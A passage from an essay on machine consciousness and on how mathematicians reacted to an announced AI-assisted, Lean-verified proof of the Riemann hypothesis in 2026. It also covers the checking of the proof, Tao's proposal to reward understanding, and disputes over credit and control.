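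That last loss suggests a secular basis for human worth that doesn't require humans to have any special trait. A man whose wife dies doesn't regard her identical twin as a replacement. He loved a particular person rather than a set of abilities, so a machine with the same abilities couldn't replace her either. This explains why people are irreplaceable to those who love them, but not why strangers matter. Leo has an answer to that, and many nonbelievers rely on equal rights. The argument also doesn't help the translator, because her customers only wanted a translation.

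Nobody yet knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived a list of indicators from leading scientific theories of consciousness and checked AI systems against them. They concluded that no system at the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but found no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. They assumed that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, which people who think feeling requires a living body reject. More capable machines will not settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept the same test results.

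If machines became conscious, Vallor could still object to judging people by the tasks they perform, but she would have to drop her claim that machines have no inner experience. Davis and Sutton would have a better case for calling the machines humanity's children, though that still wouldn't justify dispossessing the humans already here. Leo could say that human dignity was unchanged, but he would have to consider Turing's suggestion that God might give a machine a soul.

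## Mathematicians after the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 2026

Mathematicians take pride in thinking, and most of them considered the Riemann hypothesis the greatest unsolved problem. In August 2026 Anthropic said that its AI, Claude, had failed to prove it but had improved a related result. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the problem as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and an unreleased version of Claude had proved the hypothesis. He published about 17 million lines of code, which computers have checked but people do not yet understand.

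### What Alpöge and Claude proved

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. Primes such as 2, 3, 5 and 7 have no factors except 1 and themselves. They seem to turn up at random, but a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many lie below any number x. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that, for x above 2,657, the error is always less than (√x · ln x) / (8π). At a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million.

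Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers and at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, all those other points have a real part of exactly 1/2. Each of them adds a ripple to the count of primes up to x, which grows like x raised to the power of the point's real part. A single zero with a real part of 0.9 would cause errors in estimates of that count far larger than √x.

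Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. Yates (2026) says in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assumed it was true. Those results are now proved without that assumption.

A formal proof spells out every step so that a program can check it. Authors of ordinary proofs leave out steps that experts can fill in for themselves. Alpöge's proof is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that every Lean proof has to get past a small trusted program called the kernel. A proof that gets past it can still mislead people, for instance if someone has defined "prime" so oddly that the theorem becomes trivial. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled out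 such problems within a day. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.)

| Possible fault | How volunteers ruled it out |
|---|---|
| The Lean statement doesn't mean what Riemann meant | The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had examined it |
| The code doesn't run | Dozens of people compiled it |
| The code proves some other statement | Two independent tools compared its theorem with Mathlib's |
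| Lean itself has a bug | Several independent programs checked the proof, and two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one |

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three parts. The first and longest part uses much of modern number theory to put an upper limit on certain sums over primes, across long stretches of numbers. The second shows that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would eventually push those sums past the limit, so no such zero exists. The third uses a symmetry of the zeta function, which pairs each zero above 1/2 with one below, to show that there are none below either. Experts are familiar with the last two parts, and the difficulty is in the first.

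Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo used three companies' AI systems to write a 265-page guide to the proof. Rubinstein (2026) says in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it reduces the upper limit to thirteen statements and proves none of them outright. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Anthropic staff and Claude cut the code to about 300,000 lines. McBurnett also quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert in London: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

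### The reactions

The Association for Human Mathematics published its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) on the day of the announcement. It said that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it. It accused AI companies of valuing technical validity above clarity and understanding, and called for democratic oversight of them. It also said that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. That last objection was out of date by the next day, and few published proofs have been checked so thoroughly.

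On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted another claimed proof of the hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and that another expert had been reading for months. People could read this proof, unlike the successful AI proof, but it failed. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI found problems within about eight hours. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and one essential step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

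In September, after OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argued that AI had not beaten people at mathematics. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede 2026) distinguishes a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which contains ideas that people can grasp, share and use. Until recently nobody could write a very long logical proof without having the ideas first, so mathematicians rarely had to choose between the two kinds. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI produced an answer but not a solution.

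After Alpöge's announcement, De Toffoli and Duede also argued, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because they can in principle check it themselves. This is true of short proofs, but mathematicians constantly use theorems whose proofs they have never read, and for a very long proof they may be trusting a handful of referees. Anyone who reruns the Lean checks is trusting software instead, and can choose among several programs written by different people.

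"Empty" is also too strong a word for a proof that settles hundreds of other results. De Toffoli and Duede argue more convincingly that mathematicians want ideas they can use again, because a bare answer doesn't help with the next problem. But the company Axiom extended Claude's method to a related hypothesis within ten days, although its result still depends on three published theorems. Evidently, at least an AI system could reuse the method before people understood it well.

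Yates thinks this may be mathematics' equivalent of move 37, the AlphaGo move that Lee Sedol called creative. He expects people to remember it as the moment they realized that AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. The comparison describes the shock better than it describes the proof. Go players could see how move 37 affected the rest of the game, but mathematicians can't yet follow Claude's argument, though they know it works. Another difference is that Alpöge guided Claude for months and supplied some of the early ideas before it, in his words, "far outpaced" him.

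Other mathematicians are looking forward to studying the proof. The number theorists Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano have discussed what its new ideas could open up, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling them will take years. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theater to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The turnout suggests that the field is still active, contrary to the earlier claim in Romero (2026), *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, that mathematicians were witnessing "a field die", though some people might have attended even if they agreed with Romero.

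### Tao's proposal

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the most admired living mathematicians, had prepared for something like this in August. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) asked readers to suppose that AI would soon do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics, and then to work out what they wanted from the subject.

Tao starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible, and revises it whenever he sees a way to meet it without doing any good. People could submit wrong proofs, so somebody has to verify them. A verified proof might make no sense to anyone, so somebody has to explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to digest and accept it. Finally, the result should enter the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao calls this last stage canonicalization and considers it the slowest and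 most valuable.

These goals used to advance together. A mathematician who solved a hard problem usually invented a technique along the way, which other mathematicians and students then learned. The profession could therefore reward whoever was first, and the other goals would mostly follow. Tao invokes Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. AI can now produce the proof without advancing the other goals, so he expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can check, explain or absorb them.

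His remedy is to give less credit for being first and more for what he calls digestion, which means explaining results, refereeing them and working them into the subject. His rule of thumb is that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it. He would call a proof that no human can explain "incomplete", even if a computer has verified it. By that standard, Alpöge's proof is incomplete. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them and put Alpöge's last, but he noted that mathematicians could at least ask its human author for help.

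One problem with the proposal is that AI can also write explanations. Tao calls its record "decidedly mixed" because it explains trivial steps at length and interesting ones too briefly, but he expects it to improve. If universities start to reward exposition, many people may submit AI-written explanations they don't understand. Requiring a talk is a sensible precaution, since an audience can ask questions.

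Mathematicians had already begun to write rules for AI. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which Tao recommends, appeared in June 2026 with the International Mathematical Union's endorsement. Its 23 nonbinding recommendations include disclosing the use of AI, trying to credit the sources behind a result, and reserving credit and responsibility for humans. De Toffoli and Duede mention complaints that AI companies have not respected many of the recommendations.

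STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has more leverage because researchers want it to accept their papers. Every submission to its 2027 edition needs a video in which an author explains the work. The program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI, but they can submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. The video is a weaker test than Tao's talk because an author can read from a script and nobody can interrupt.

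### An old value or a new defense?

A skeptic could say that mathematicians began to stress understanding just as machines took over proving theorems. That would be social creativity, in which a group protects its standing by changing the basis on which it is compared with others. Some evidence supports this. The philosophy paper *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) treated discovering proofs as a central part of mathematics and argued that settling open questions would remain hard for computers. The profession's rewards also favored discovery. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but no comparable sum for the best explanation of one.

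But mathematicians made much the same complaint about a computer-assisted proof fifty years ago. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, proved the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. They showed that any map needing a fifth color would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. They then used a computer to show that the smallest such map could contain none of them. The computer ran for more than a thousand hours, too long for anyone to check its work by hand.

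The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this proof meant admitting something like an experiment into mathematics, since no person could survey the whole proof. The mathematician Paul Halmos later complained that it relied on an oracle. Some critics worried about errors, but many felt that they had learned too little. Wounded pride doesn't explain this reaction well, because the computer had only worked through a huge list of cases that people had designed.

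The geometer William Thurston wrote in his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* that the dispute had little to do with doubts about the theorem and reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". He thought mathematicians succeed when their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, not when they fill a quota of theorems.

Thurston had learned this partly from his own mistake. As a young man he proved theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, so quickly that other mathematicians began advising students to avoid the subject. People told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Mathematicians left it even though plenty of good questions remained. In his later work he put more effort into giving others the background they needed to follow him. Even though a human had proved them, the results discouraged people because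 they came faster than anyone could absorb them.

This history supports wanting to understand a proof, but not the stricter claim that an unintelligible proof solves nothing. Most mathematicians came to accept the four-color theorem as proved while hoping for a better proof. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), earlier technological challenges of this sort moved mathematics closer to the natural sciences, where both theory and well-designed experiments count as evidence. De Toffoli and Duede are therefore asking for more than the profession did after 1976.

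Mathematicians have long valued understanding, then, but they now rank it higher. Thurston himself called explaining and teaching "non-credit-producing" activities. Tao can explain the change without appealing to pride, because rewarding first proofs worked until AI separated proof from understanding. Hurt pride would have changed the ranking at the same time, so we can't use the timing to decide which explanation is right. I find Tao's more convincing because it also fits the four-color dispute and Thurston's experience with foliations, though the same person could easily have both motives.

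### If AI's proofs become clear

The two explanations predict different reactions to an AI proof that people find clear. Mathematicians who want understanding should welcome it, teach it and stop complaining that AI proofs are unintelligible, even if no human helped to find it. Mathematicians who are defending their standing should object to something else, such as its lack of a human author.

A small test came in October, when AI proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that allows the zeros to have real parts other than 1/2 but keeps those real parts at least a fixed distance from 1. Human experts managed to understand the proof, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes a mathematician who called the implications "staggering". One would expect that reaction from people who want understanding, but a single mathematician's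 enthusiasm doesn't show what the profession as a whole thinks.

De Toffoli and Duede said in September that even an intelligible AI proof would not do everything mathematicians do, since they also develop concepts, ask new questions, connect distant areas, teach, and value beauty and depth. This list could be an excuse prepared in advance or an honest statement of what they care about. Because it is published, others can check whether they stick to it. If AI starts inventing concepts that mathematicians find useful, and developing concepts then disappears from the list, the case that it was an excuse will be much stronger.

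It may be hard to tell whether a proof is really clear. Tao warns that AI can polish a proof until it is "easy to read and hard to learn from". Human authors tend to spend longer on the steps that gave them trouble, which shows readers where to slow down. A readable proof may also differ from the one the computer checked. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof did not match the Lean proof published with it. A better test of clarity is whether people who have studied a proof can use its ideas on a different problem.

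Understanding is also a suspiciously safe thing to value, because AI can find, check and explain a proof but can't understand it for someone else. That doesn't make the value a sham, since nobody can learn the piano for someone else either, and people wanted to play it long before there were recordings to compete with. In October, *An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) proposed an experiment in using AI to improve human understanding instead of replacing it.

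### Credit, control and purpose

Mathematicians fear losing their jobs and credit for their work, their control over research, and their sense of what mathematics is for. A clear proof would affect these three fears differently.

AI could worsen mathematicians' problems with jobs and credit by leaving them less to do. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to pay Alpöge its $1 million prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era". A public quarrel over credit had already broken out in September, when OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. According to the blogger Simon Willison, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent almost a year on related problems with AI's help, and Buckmaster objected to OpenAI's conduct.

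Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT compare credit for theorems to gold in a city that uses it as money. If strangers who can make gold arrive, people have little reason to fight over it, and eventually it stops working as money. McBurnett, who quotes their essay, notes that Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July. Etingof and Gerovitch tell young mathematicians that "there is no race with AI to win", but a graduate student looking for a job is still competing with other graduate students and needs to know what hiring committees will reward instead of theorems.

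The Association for Human Mathematics discusses control over research together with unreadable proofs, but the two problems are separate. Alpöge used a model that outsiders can't use, and even a perfectly clear proof from that model would leave Anthropic with the same advantage. But outsiders checked the proof with tools that anyone can use, and they can study and extend it without Anthropic's permission. The leading companies control access to their strongest models, and therefore much of the choice of which problems to attack next. Universities could regain some of that choice if they had comparable models of their own, even if those models also took over work that mathematicians do now.

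The loss of purpose varies from person to person. Yates compares the news to waking up and finding that a mountain he had always seen from his window had vanished, with the other landmarks likely to follow. De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians needn't retreat to the usual consolation that people still enjoy chess and Go, because mathematics was never just a game. A clear proof would please someone who wanted to know why the primes behave as they do, but it wouldn't console someone who wanted to be the one to find out. As a student, Alpöge planned to take on the problem decades later and began learning the tools he might need, but now he has to learn his own proof.
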